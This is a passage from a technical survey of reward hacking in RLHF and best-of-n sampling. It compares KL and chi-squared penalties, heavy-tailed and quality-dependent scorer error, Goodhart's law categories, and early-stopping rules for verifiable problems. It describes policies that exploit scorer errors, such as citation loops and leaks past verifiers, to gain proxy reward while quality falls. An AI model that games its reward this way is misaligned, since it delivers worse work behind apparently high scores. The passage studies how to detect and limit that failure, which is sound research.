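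Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of reshaping rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a model with 2 billion parameters, and another AI model judged its responses against those it gave before this training. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, adjusted for length. Their own method subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. The model trained with this method won 70.8%, and the model trained on scores rescaled using the lowest and highest seen so far won 67.0%.

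Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean won no comparisons. Those bounds can rise with the scores, so they do not impose a fixed ceiling, which may be why the method failed. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to steadier training of the critic, a second network that predicts future reward. The benefit was smaller with a training algorithm without a critic. Their results are therefore good evidence that bounding rewards helps, but only weak evidence that heavy tails caused the failures.

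Bounding the reward introduces a new error if true quality is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

Developers can also correct the scorer before optimising against it, but they need labels on the right outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse the case where an expert label corrects the scorer only on the output it belongs to. Suppose 100 equally likely bad outputs have a total probability of 0.001 under π0. Labels on 71,000 ordinary samples from π0 would miss about 49 of them on average, and the researchers prove that the labels would miss at least 12 with 95% probability. They propose envelope sampling,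 which draws outputs from a model already optimised against the flawed scorer and gives extra weight to the rarer ones. If optimisation is strong enough, about 1,540 such labels correct all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the scorer's, which they acknowledge developers typically cannot verify.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

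Another remedy is to change the measure of divergence. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E_π[π(y)/π0(y)] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² increases far more than KL when a very rare response becomes common. In the table for Theorem 1, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats, while χ² rises from 10,000 to 100 million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to prove a lower bound on true quality. Let r be the correlation between U and V under π0, let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations under π0, and let Δ stand for the change in a mean from π0 to the new policy. Then

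ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The scaled proxy U/σ_U equals r·V/σ_V plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with V and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift any variable's mean by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore add at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the mean of the scaled proxy, and any further rise must come from quality.

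The bound requires a positive correlation, finite variances under π0, and a policy that only does things π0 could do. It does not require light tails or independence. It allows an error whose tail probability falls as x⁻³, but not one whose tail probability falls as x⁻², because the variance is then infinite.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and derive a sharper one:

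ΔV/σ_V ≥ r · ΔU/σ_U − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (ΔU/σ_U)²).

With standard normal quality and the uncapped x⁻³ error, r is 0.76. The policy with the highest mean proxy reward at χ² = 0.25 raises quality by about 0.38. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a gain of 0.23, and the sharper bound guarantees nearly all of the 0.38.

A loose χ² limit is much less useful, because it keeps the proxy reward finite but can still lose nearly all the quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy under such a limit multiplies π0 by U − t where the score exceeds a threshold t, and gives all other responses zero probability. For the same quality and error, numerical integration shows that mean quality peaks at about 1.1, when χ² is between 10 and 20. At a χ² of 4 million, the mean proxy reward is about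 300 and mean quality is 0.02.

Experiments give χ² some support. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The true reward was 16.37 before training and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best weight for each penalty, it reached 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under χ². That is a small difference given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Finding the best weights required the true reward, which developers do not have.

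In tasks with many steps, the choice of distributions to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalties on the choice of action in each state did not improve on the original policy, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalties on the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits worked well with either divergence, but they require an extra network to estimate the divergence during training. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

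Zhang and colleagues tested heavy tails directly by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not change the outcome of best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²), it usually rose and levelled off. But all the penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stricter. This could explain part of the improvement.

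A χ² penalty also strongly discourages making rare good responses more likely. Suppose one response in a million correctly solves a hard problem. Raising its probability to one half produces a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats but a χ² divergence of about 250,000. A χ² limit strict enough to exclude equally rare exploits would exclude the solution too.

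## Error that depends on quality

Most of the guarantees so far assume that error is independent of quality. A real scorer may make larger errors on bad responses than on good ones, and a trick that inflates its score may also make the response worse. With this kind of dependence, even normally distributed error can push quality below its starting level. Other kinds of dependence make the crossover happen earlier, later or not at all.

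### When quality can peak under tilting

A small increase in λ makes responses with above-average scores more common and the others rarer, in proportion to U − E[U]. The mean of any quantity therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with U. For quality, this means

dE[V]/dλ = Var(V) + Cov(V, X),

where both terms refer to the tilted policy, not to π0.

Quality can stop rising only when the covariance between quality and error falls to −Var(V). A response that is one unit better than another then has, on average, one unit less error. A weaker negative relationship slows the gain in quality but doesn't reverse it.

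In the earlier example with one genuine response and one exploit, quality peaked at λ = 2.01, where Var(V) is 1.02 and Cov(V, X) is −1.02. Under π0, the correlation between quality and error was only −0.0001, so a developer who measured it before training would have thought the two were unrelated. If quality and error are fully independent under π0, they remain independent after tilting, but a near-zero correlation may not stay near zero.

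*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The training signal for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Tilting the student slightly towards tokens with a high signal reduces its divergence from the teacher at a rate equal to the signal's variance. If the value of each continuation stays fixed, the tilt changes the true return at a rate equal to the covariance between signal and return. When that covariance is negative, the tilt makes the student more like the teacher but worse at the task.

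The total change in quality since the start of training has a similar formula. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives it for any quantity, and for quality it reads

E_λ[V] − E_0[V] = Cov_0(V, e^(λU)) / Z,

where the subscript 0 refers to π0. Quality ends up below its starting level exactly when V and e^(λU) have a negative covariance under π0. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so this can happen even if V and U are almost perfectly correlated. In the two-response example, their correlation is above 0.999. The covariance with e^(λU) nevertheless turns negative at λ = 4.6, when 99% of responses are exploits.

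### Exploits that change quality

In the rare-exploit model, a citation loop added an exponential payoff to the score and left quality unchanged. We now assume that the loop crowds out useful content, so exploiting responses have a mean quality of −δ instead of zero. A negative δ describes an exploit that comes with better work, such as a long list of sources in a well-researched answer. The formulas and figures below are calculated from this constructed model.

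The error route now costs log(1/ε) + (v + δ)²/2 + (t − v)/s nats. The cheapest split has v = 1/s − δ, and equating its cost with t²/2 gives

t× = 1/s + √(2(log(1/ε) + δ/s)).

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and s = 1:

| δ | t× | n× | Exact t× | Quality after the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (harmful) | 5.74 | about 14 million | 5.15 | −1 |
| 0 | 5.29 | about 1.2 million | 4.66 | 1 |
| −2 (helpful) | 4.80 | about 99,000 | 4.12 | 3 |

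Harmful exploits take over later than harmless ones and do more damage. Each unit of harm requires another unit of payoff to reach the same score, which adds 1/s nats. To leading order, the harmful exploit in the table takes over at the same point as a harmless exploit that is 7.4 times rarer. Even the helpful exploit lowers quality at the crossover, from 4.8 to 3, because it replaces responses whose whole score came from quality.

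Large payoffs almost cancel the delay. With a mean payoff of 100, an exploit that lowers quality by 100 is delayed by only one nat. This raises n× from about 10,400 to 28,000, and beyond that point quality falls to about −100.

Mean quality again starts to fall well before the crossover. If a developer keeps every response with U ≥ t and δ is 2, exact mean quality peaks at about 4.3 near t = 4.4. It falls to 2.2 at the exact crossover and is below zero from t = 5.54, where one response in 10 million passes the threshold.

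Under a KL penalty, mean quality is λ − δq, where q is the probability of an exploit and δ is the quality lost per exploit. With δ = 2, mean quality peaks at 0.99 when the divergence is just under 1 nat. It is still 0.98 at 10 nats, and exploits make up half of all responses only at about 37,000 nats. Mean quality falls this slowly because the tilted policy raises its mean score through a few exploits with enormous scores, each of which lowers quality by only two units.

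That protection disappears if the harm grows with the error. Suppose an exploit has a mean error of 2 and loses one unit of quality for every two units of error. Its net contribution to the score is then exponential with mean 1, so the scores have the same distribution as with the harmless exploit. The same tilt produces the same number of exploits and the same divergence, but mean quality is now 0.89 at a divergence of 0.41 nats, zero at 1.46 nats and −90 at 91 nats.

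### More noise on worse responses

Error can also depend on quality without being correlated with it. A scorer's mistakes might average zero at every level of quality but vary more on bad responses than on good ones. Gui and colleagues analyse this case for bounded quality V, where the error given V = v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). They prove that if σ is continuous and is largest at a single quality level, the mean quality of the best-of-n response tends to that level as n grows.

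A response of quality v needs an error of t − v, which costs

(t − v)²/(2σ(v)²)

nats. When t is large, the term t²/(2σ(v)²) outweighs the others, and it depends on quality only through σ. The response's own quality enters at order t, which is too small to compete. Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift". If the scorer is noisiest on the worst responses, the winner eventually has the worst possible quality. If it is noisiest on average ones, quality returns to average.

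Their simulations drew V uniformly between −√3 and √3, with mean 0 and variance 1. In one set, σ(v) was a·exp(−v/√3), which makes the error 7.4 times as wide for the worst responses as for the best. They used six values of a, each chosen to give a different correlation between U and V.

The crossover for this set-up is easy to derive, although Gui and colleagues do not give it. For scores above √3, the cheapest response is always at one end of the quality range. The two ends cost the same at

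t× = √3 (e² + 1)/(e² − 1) ≈ 2.27,

whatever a is. At that score, the best response needs an error of 0.54 and the worst needs 4.01, and each of these is 1.47/a standard deviations for its own level of quality. The cost is 1.086/a² nats, which gives the values of n× in the table.

| Correlation of U with V | n× (leading order) | n at which simulated quality peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 6 |
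| 0.7 | 6.6 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 4,400 | no decline up to 512 |
| 0.95 | 83 million | no decline up to 512 |

The agreement is closer than a comparison of exponents would be expected to give when the exponents are this small. At a correlation of 0.5, quality fell by 1.94 between its peak and n = 512. Since quality cannot exceed 1.73, the selected response must have ended up worse than a randomly picked one. At 0.8, quality still fell by 0.60, although the scorer's rank accuracy was 0.83. When Gui and colleagues reversed the pattern by making the error widest for the best responses, quality kept rising through n = 512 at all six correlations.

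A KL penalty does not prevent this failure. Under a tilt of λ, a response of quality v has a mean error of λσ(v)², so

Cov(V, X) = λ Cov(V, σ(V)²).

This is zero under π0, but if the noise shrinks as quality improves, it becomes negative as soon as λ is positive. In the simulated setup, the best and worst responses have equal weight, to leading order, at a tilt of about 0.96/a², or 3.1 for a correlation of 0.8. Independent normal error does not lower quality at any tilt.

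Noise that grows with the size of V in both directions can be harmless. Gui and colleagues also tested an error proportional to V times a normal variable. They used a uniform range from −√3 to √3, so the noise is equally wide at both ends, the terms of order t² cancel, and the better response is selected. Quality kept rising in this test. They show that if the worst possible quality were further from zero than the best, the quality of the best-of-n response would tend to the worst possible value.

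### A counterexample with a different limit

Kwa and colleagues wanted a condition weaker than independence under which light-tailed error would still allow mean quality to rise without limit. They give a counterexample to one such condition, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In the counterexample, quality V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. They state that mean quality tends to 0 as the threshold on proxy reward rises.

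The limit appears to be 1. At a high threshold, nearly every passing response has V between −1 and 1, because reaching t through quality alone costs t²/2 nats and the error route costs only about (t − 1)²/8. Within that range, the cost of the required error is

(t − v)²/8 = t²/8 − tv/4 + v²/8.

The middle term favours higher quality, and its effect grows with t. It acts like a tilt of t/4 and eventually concentrates the responses just below V = 1. Numerical integration gives these values:

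| Threshold t | Mean quality |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

A limit of 0 would be correct if the error inside the range were heavy-tailed, because it would then carry no information about V. The weaker condition still fails despite this mistake. Quality would grow without limit if error with variance 4 affected all responses equally, but removing the scorer's errors on the best responses caps it at 1.

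Gui and colleagues describe an order of priority that covers these cases: an extreme score is explained first by the heaviest tail, then by the widest error, and last by the highest quality. In the counterexample, error has the same width everywhere between −1 and 1, so quality is the deciding factor.

### Heavy tails without a crossover

Now suppose that quality and error share a random scale:

V = W·A and X = W·B,

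where A and B are independent normal variables with mean zero, and W is positive, heavy-tailed and independent of both. W might be the size of a bet proposed by a trading system. Doubling the bet doubles both the true profit and the scorer's mistake about it.

For any fixed W, quality and error are independent normal variables, so the mean of V given U = t is t·σ_A²/(σ_A² + σ_B²). W cancels from the fraction, so averaging over W doesn't change the mean, and neither the heavy tail nor the strength of selection produces a crossover.

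The argument extends to every jointly elliptical distribution with finite means, centred at zero. The density of such a distribution depends on v and x only through a quadratic form. For some constant κ, this form has no cross term when written in terms of U and V − κU, so changing the sign of V − κU leaves the density unchanged. The mean of V − κU given U is therefore zero, which gives E[V | U = t] = κt.

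When quality and error are independent, with tails like exp(−√x) and error twice as wide as quality, mean quality returns to its unoptimised level. An elliptical distribution with the same ratio of widths keeps quality at 20% of the score. The elliptical assumption is restrictive, however, because it gives quality and error equally heavy tails and makes extreme errors coincide with extreme quality, good or bad.

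The reader who suggested elliptical distributions to Thomas and Kwa considered them a weaker assumption than independence. One of the two replied that they could arise if every property of a response affected both its quality and its error, but he doubted that this was as natural as independence. He argued that a property that makes a person irrationally approve of a response is probably specialised for winning approval and need not greatly raise or lower quality.

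### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify failures by the correlation between U and V among the top fraction α of scores. This correlation goes to zero in the weak form of Goodhart's law, making further optimisation useless, and becomes negative in the strong form, making further optimisation harmful. Their example of the weak form has uniformly distributed quality and independent, exponentially distributed error, and the correlation is exactly zero once selection is strict enough.

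Independent power-law error can produce the strong form. Suppose the error's density falls as x^(−5). Errors above a high level x then exceed it by x/3 on average. To pass a threshold of 10, a response of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass score 13.3 on average. A response of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those that pass score 13 on average. Among the responses that pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can fall to about −1/2 and later returns to zero as mean quality settles at its unoptimised value.

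In their worst case, error is not independent of quality. Quality V is at most zero, and −V is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every quality v, but its density falls as a power law with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − v), so worse responses have heavier-tailed errors. As selection for high proxy reward becomes stricter, the mean quality of the selected responses goes to minus infinity.

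This happens extremely slowly. For errors of about unit size, comparing exponents gives a most probable quality near 1 − √(log t) at score t, compared with a mean of −1 before selection. At a score of 1,000 it is −1.6, and reaching that score already takes about 25 nats, or 70 billion samples. The example proves that a fixed error variance gives no protection in the limit, but it is not evidence that a developer would see much damage from this mechanism in practice.

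Majka and El-Mhamdi later removed the independence assumption and redefined the categories:

| Category | Correlation of U and V among top scores | Mean quality under strong selection |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | goes to its maximum |
| Benign | goes to zero | goes to its maximum |
| Weak | unrestricted | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | unrestricted | goes to its minimum |

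Uniform quality with independent power-law error is thus an example of the strong law under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definitions and of the weak law under the later definitions. Mean quality falls during optimisation, but only back to its starting value.

In the new example of the strong law, quality is exponentially distributed and error follows a power law, with large errors occurring mainly when quality is close to zero. Mean quality at a high threshold t is about (η/t)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b is the exponent of the error's density. As t grows, mean quality goes to zero, the lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that it falls faster when the error tail is lighter, which corresponds to a larger b.

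That conclusion depends on comparing different tails at the same score. A lighter tail is no worse when the same fraction of responses passes. That fraction is also about (η/t)^(b−1), so mean quality roughly equals it whatever b is. If one response in 1,000 passes, mean quality is about 0.001 under any of these tails.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when quality and error are both light-tailed, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables with quality varying more than error. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, bounded quality and normal error of unequal width made selection harmful, so the conclusion does not hold for light tails in general.

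### Two different correlations

The correlation of U with V measures how well the score tracks quality. The correlation of V with X, here called ρ, measures whether error tends to rise or fall with quality. They are related by

Corr(U, V) = (σ_V + ρσ_X)/σ_U,

so a given value of one is compatible with many values of the other.

| Source | Correlation that varies | Correlation of V with X |
|---|---|---|
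| Gui and colleagues | U with V, from 0.5 to 0.95 | zero throughout |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | U with V, through the size of the error | zero, even in their worst case |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, normal case | V with X, through their covariance | positive, negative or zero |

A higher correlation between U and V mostly delays failure and makes it smaller. Gui and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95, using independent Student t error with 2.5 degrees of freedom. The quality peak moved from n = 12 to n = 32, and the drop by n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. Quality still eventually returns to the unoptimised mean.

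El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a fraction of responses smaller than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation of U with V. This minimum is 48% for r = 0.9 and 14% for r = 0.99. The rule comes from cases with independent heavy-tailed error, and it is far too cautious elsewhere. With independent normal error, quality improves at every level of selection. In Gui and colleagues' simulation with unequal noise and r = 0.8, the rule sets the minimum at 75%, yet quality rose until n = 32.

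Choosing the option with the highest proxy score can give a poor result even when the proxy correlates strongly with true quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy score was based on an underestimate of how easily those tastes shift, and its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539.

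### Is independence plausible?

Several readers of Thomas and Kwa's posts objected that real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. One did not expect error to behave like random noise, because a proxy usually works in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it and fails in unfamiliar ones. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

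Another reader accepted the paper's advice that a developer should either have reason to think a scorer's errors are light-tailed or explain why dependence would help. He argued that without a realistic case of independence, only the second half of that advice has any content. He also asked whether independence was assumed because it produced the desired result.

One author replied that they had assumed independence because it was easier than more realistic assumptions. The proof had been hard, and they wanted feedback before making it more complicated. He still thought the result was useful, because error and quality are sometimes approximately independent and the basic reasons behind the proof extend to other cases. They had looked for a simple assumption about dependence that would drive quality to minus infinity, but every candidate was too complicated.

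The same author drew a more worrying lesson from the counterexample whose error stays between −1 and 1. When normal error is independent of quality, selection succeeds partly because the scorer overrates excellent responses as often and as much as mediocre ones. He called this success fragile and said it happened "for the wrong reason". A developer who made the scorer more accurate only on excellent responses could worsen the outcome of strong selection. The correction to the limit, from 0 to 1, does not affect this argument.

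In their later paper, Kwa and colleagues consider dependence between error and quality the most likely explanation for a conflict between theory and experiment. The reward models they examined had light-tailed scores. If error were independent of quality, light tails should rule out the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that optimising strongly for error activates features of the reward model that are bad for true quality. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in the models they examined, or that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than theirs.

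## Right and wrong answers on checkable problems

On some tasks, a developer can check whether a response is correct. For example, an arithmetic problem has one answer, and a program either passes a full set of tests or fails. On these tasks, quality V is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct response with a high score got there by the quality route, and an incorrect response with a high score got there by the error route. The mean and spread of the error X can differ between correct and incorrect responses.

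### A contest between two maxima

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) starts from the fact that best-of-n returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. If a fraction p of responses are correct, a sample of n contains about np correct responses and n(1 − p) incorrect ones.

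Extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values, describes each of these maxima by a typical size and a typical amount of random variation. For large n, accuracy depends on the gap between the two typical maxima relative to that variation. Accuracy tends to 1 if this relative gap grows without limit in favour of correct responses, to 0 if it grows without limit in favour of incorrect ones, and to a level in between if it settles at a finite value.

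The maximum of n normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is typically about μ + σ√(2 log n). As n grows, the highest score therefore eventually comes from the group with the larger spread, as in the earlier cases of unequal error variance. The means determine which group it comes from only if the spreads are equal. The in-between regime requires correct and incorrect responses to have identical score distributions.

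For small n, how the scores of correct and incorrect responses compare on average matters more. With n = 2, accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, where q is the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. This is higher than p only if q is above one half. For normal scores, that means μ_c > μ_w, where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and incorrect responses. Combining the behavior at small n with the limit for large n gives four patterns.

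| Means | Spreads | Accuracy from n = 1 to 2 | Limit | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ_c > μ_w | σ_c ≥ σ_w | rises | 1 | steady improvement |
| μ_c < μ_w | σ_c > σ_w | falls | 1 | decline, then recovery |
| μ_c > μ_w | σ_c < σ_w | rises | 0 | improvement, then decline |
| μ_c < μ_w | σ_c ≤ σ_w | falls | 0 | steady decline |

Even in the favourable cases, the failure rate falls much more slowly than it would with a perfect checker, where it is (1 − p)^n and so falls exponentially. For normal scores with σ_c > σ_w, Yano and colleagues show that it falls only about as fast as n^(−(σ_c²/σ_w² − 1)). If the means are equal and the correct scores have a 10% larger spread, taking ten times as many samples cuts the failure rate by little more than a third.

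### The turnover is where the costs are equal

The third pattern in the table, improvement followed by decline, is the one Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. They estimate when the decline sets in by finding the n at which the two typical maxima are equal:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The same formula follows from the rate functions. Leaving aside how common correct responses are, a score of t costs (t − μ_c)²/(2σ_c²) nats for a correct response and (t − μ_w)²/(2σ_w²) for an incorrect one. Above both means, these costs are equal when t is the same number z of standard deviations above each mean. Solving μ_c + zσ_c = μ_w + zσ_w gives

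z = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c).

Each route then costs z²/2 nats, and exp(z²/2) is n*. The turnover is therefore the leading-order crossover n×.

A small change in the spreads changes n* greatly. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the spreads differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as only a rough scale for the best n, but report that it matched the best n well in simulations with normally distributed scores. How well it matches depends on the spreads. The next table gives values from numerical integration for σ_c = 1, a mean difference of 1 and equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses.

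| σ_w | n* | Accuracy at n* | Best accuracy | n at which accuracy is back to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 64% | 65%, at n = 5 | 63 |
| 1.25 | 3,000 | 63% | 74%, at n = 30 | 47,000 |

In the first row, a developer who stopped at n* would lose almost nothing. In the second row, n* is a hundred times too large, and stopping there would lose nearly half of the improvement.

At the crossover, selection has lost all its benefit. Correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to exceed a score that is z standard deviations above both groups' means. A developer who kept every response above that score would keep the same fraction of each group, so accuracy would return to p. The formula for n* gives a lower value than the n at which this happens because it omits the prefactor of the normal tail.

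When correct responses are rare, incorrect ones may outnumber them at every score, so there is no crossover. This happens with σ_w = 1.25 and p = 0.1. Raising the score cutoff can still increase accuracy from 10% to about 25% before accuracy falls again. Yano and colleagues give a corrected equation that includes p, but leave it out of their method because it made very little difference to accuracy in their tests.

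### The same contest under a KL penalty

The crossover for a tilted policy also has a simple form, which follows from the definitions and is not in the paper. The average of exp(λU) over normal scores is exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), so a tilt of λ changes the log-odds of a correct response to

log(p/(1 − p)) + λ(μ_c − μ_w) − λ²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2.

The term in λ favours the group with the higher mean, and the term in λ² favours the group with the larger spread. If half of all responses are correct under π0, the log-odds return to zero at

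λ× = 2(μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w² − σ_c²).

This value is exact. For other values of p, the same tilt brings accuracy back to its starting level, whatever that was.

Accuracy is highest when the tilt is half of λ×. With σ_c = 1, a mean difference of 1 and p = 0.5, it peaks at 60% for σ_w = 1.5 and at 71% for σ_w = 1.25. Correct responses from the tilted policy score higher on average than incorrect ones until the peak, where the two averages are equal. A developer who regularly checked a few responses for correctness could treat equal averages as a warning that further training would lower accuracy.

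In the two examples, λ× is 1.6 and 3.56, which correspond to KL divergences of 2.1 and 8.1 nats. These are close to the values of log n*, 2 and 8 nats, so to leading order neither optimisation method delays the crossover relative to the other.

### Six reward models and 10,000 responses per problem

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K), one of formal proofs and one of programming contest problems. They scored 10,000 responses for each pair with six reward models and simulated best-of-n 1,000 times for each n.

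In 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher mean score and incorrect responses had the larger variance, the condition under which performance improves and then declines. The researchers suggest that this pattern may indicate frequent reward hacking. But average accuracy kept rising up to n = 8,192 for all four reward models in their detailed results.

One possible explanation is that n* is often too large to reach in practice. Putting the paper's average means and variances into the formula gives n* of about 4 for one reward model (RAMO) on MATH, about 280 for another on GSM8K, and more than 10⁴⁰ for a third on answers to MATH from a weaker language model. Averages over many problems are crude inputs, but the range is so wide that the condition alone is little help in predicting what happens at a practical number of samples.

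A large variance can also come from unusually low scores, which best-of-n sampling never selects. On GSM8K, for five of the six reward models, the upper tail of the incorrect scores was at most three quarters as long as the lower tail. A normal distribution cannot represent this difference because it is symmetric. For RAMO's scores on MATH, a goodness-of-fit test accepted a normal distribution for 47% of the sets of correct responses and only about 5% of the sets of incorrect ones. The formula for n* depends on scores being normal, although the general theory of competing maxima does not.

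### Stopping without knowing which answers are right

A developer who uses best-of-n doesn't know which responses are correct, and so cannot measure the four quantities in the formula. Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone. After each new response, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to all the scores so far for that problem. They treat the cluster with the higher mean as the correct responses and the other as the incorrect ones. Sampling stops once three conditions hold:

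- the sample has at least 32 responses;
- the lower-scoring cluster has the larger spread;
- the estimated n* is no larger than the current sample.

The minimum is 32 because the approximation for normal maxima is still off by 3 to 4% at that size. The table shows accuracy with a planned sample of 8,192. Its middle columns cover only the problems where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All problems: full sample / early stopping | Hacking problems: best smaller sample | Hacking problems: full sample | Hacking problems: early stopping | Samples saved |
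|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% / 37.3% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% / 37.6% | 26.1% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% / 39.4% | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% / 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves between a fifth and a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It is much less effective as a protection against reward hacking. On the affected problems, it roughly doubles accuracy for three of the reward models, but a fixed sample of between 32 and 512 responses would have done considerably better. This is expected because the rule targets n*, which can be far larger than the best n.

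The near-zero accuracies partly reflect how the researchers chose the problems. At n = 8,192 out of 10,000 stored responses, the highest-scoring response is selected in more than half of the simulations. That response will therefore be wrong on most problems where accuracy declined.

Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping rule at the same average number of samples. Accuracy was about equal at 32 samples. At 1,024, their rule reached 33.9%, compared with 32.2% for the best of the five.

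### Is the higher-scoring cluster the correct one?

The rule depends on correct responses forming the higher-scoring cluster. Yano and colleagues checked the true labels and found that incorrect responses had the higher mean score in 11.1% of cases. In most of these, the incorrect responses also had the larger spread. The rule then treats the wider cluster as the correct one and never stops, so it does no worse than ordinary best-of-n.

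The rule can do harm when incorrect responses have a higher mean reward but correct ones have a larger spread. Accuracy then falls at first and recovers later, and the rule may stop sampling before the recovery. This happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 would reduce that share to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases in which stopping can help from 71% to 57%.

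Other evidence mostly supports the assumption. *UniScale* (2026) analysed 105,840 scored answers to 210 questions. A random correct answer outscored a random incorrect one about 81% of the time, and the scores of incorrect answers varied widely rather than being systematically high. Pooling answers to different questions inflates such figures, because answers to easy questions tend to be correct and to score well. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found 79% when software-engineering tasks were pooled, but 75% when answers were compared within a task. The assumption is less safe for code, where Gui and colleagues found that several reward models chose worse than random as soon as n exceeded 1.

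All of these checks compare correct responses with incorrect ones, but they don't show whether the two fitted clusters correspond to those groups. A mixture of two normal distributions will also fit a single group of scores with a long lower tail, using a narrow cluster at the top and a wide one below. That shape triggers the rule, and it can arise when every response is wrong or every response is right. Stopping early does no harm in those two cases, which may account for some of the saved samples. But when correct responses are rare, mistaking one group for two could stop the search before it finds a correct response.

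### A verifier that only passes or fails

When developers train models on checkable problems, they often use a verifier that accepts or rejects each response. The proxy reward U is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, which we call leaks. A correct response has V = 1 and X = 0, and a leak has V = 0 and X = 1. Both have U = 1.

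In the two-response crossover formula, a leak (a wrong response that the checker accepts) gets the same score as a correct response, so optimizing for the score doesn't change the ratio between them. If a model initially answers correctly 60% of the time and gives a leak 6% of the time, the ratio stays at 10 to 1 under any KL penalty. As the penalty weakens, accuracy rises towards 0.60/0.66, or 91%, and leaks rise towards 9%. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe ideal training of this kind as a filter, because it removes rejected responses without changing the relative proportions of accepted ones.

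Selection leads to the same ceiling. Iyengar considers drawing n responses and returning a random accepted one, if there is any. The probability of returning a correct answer is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n),

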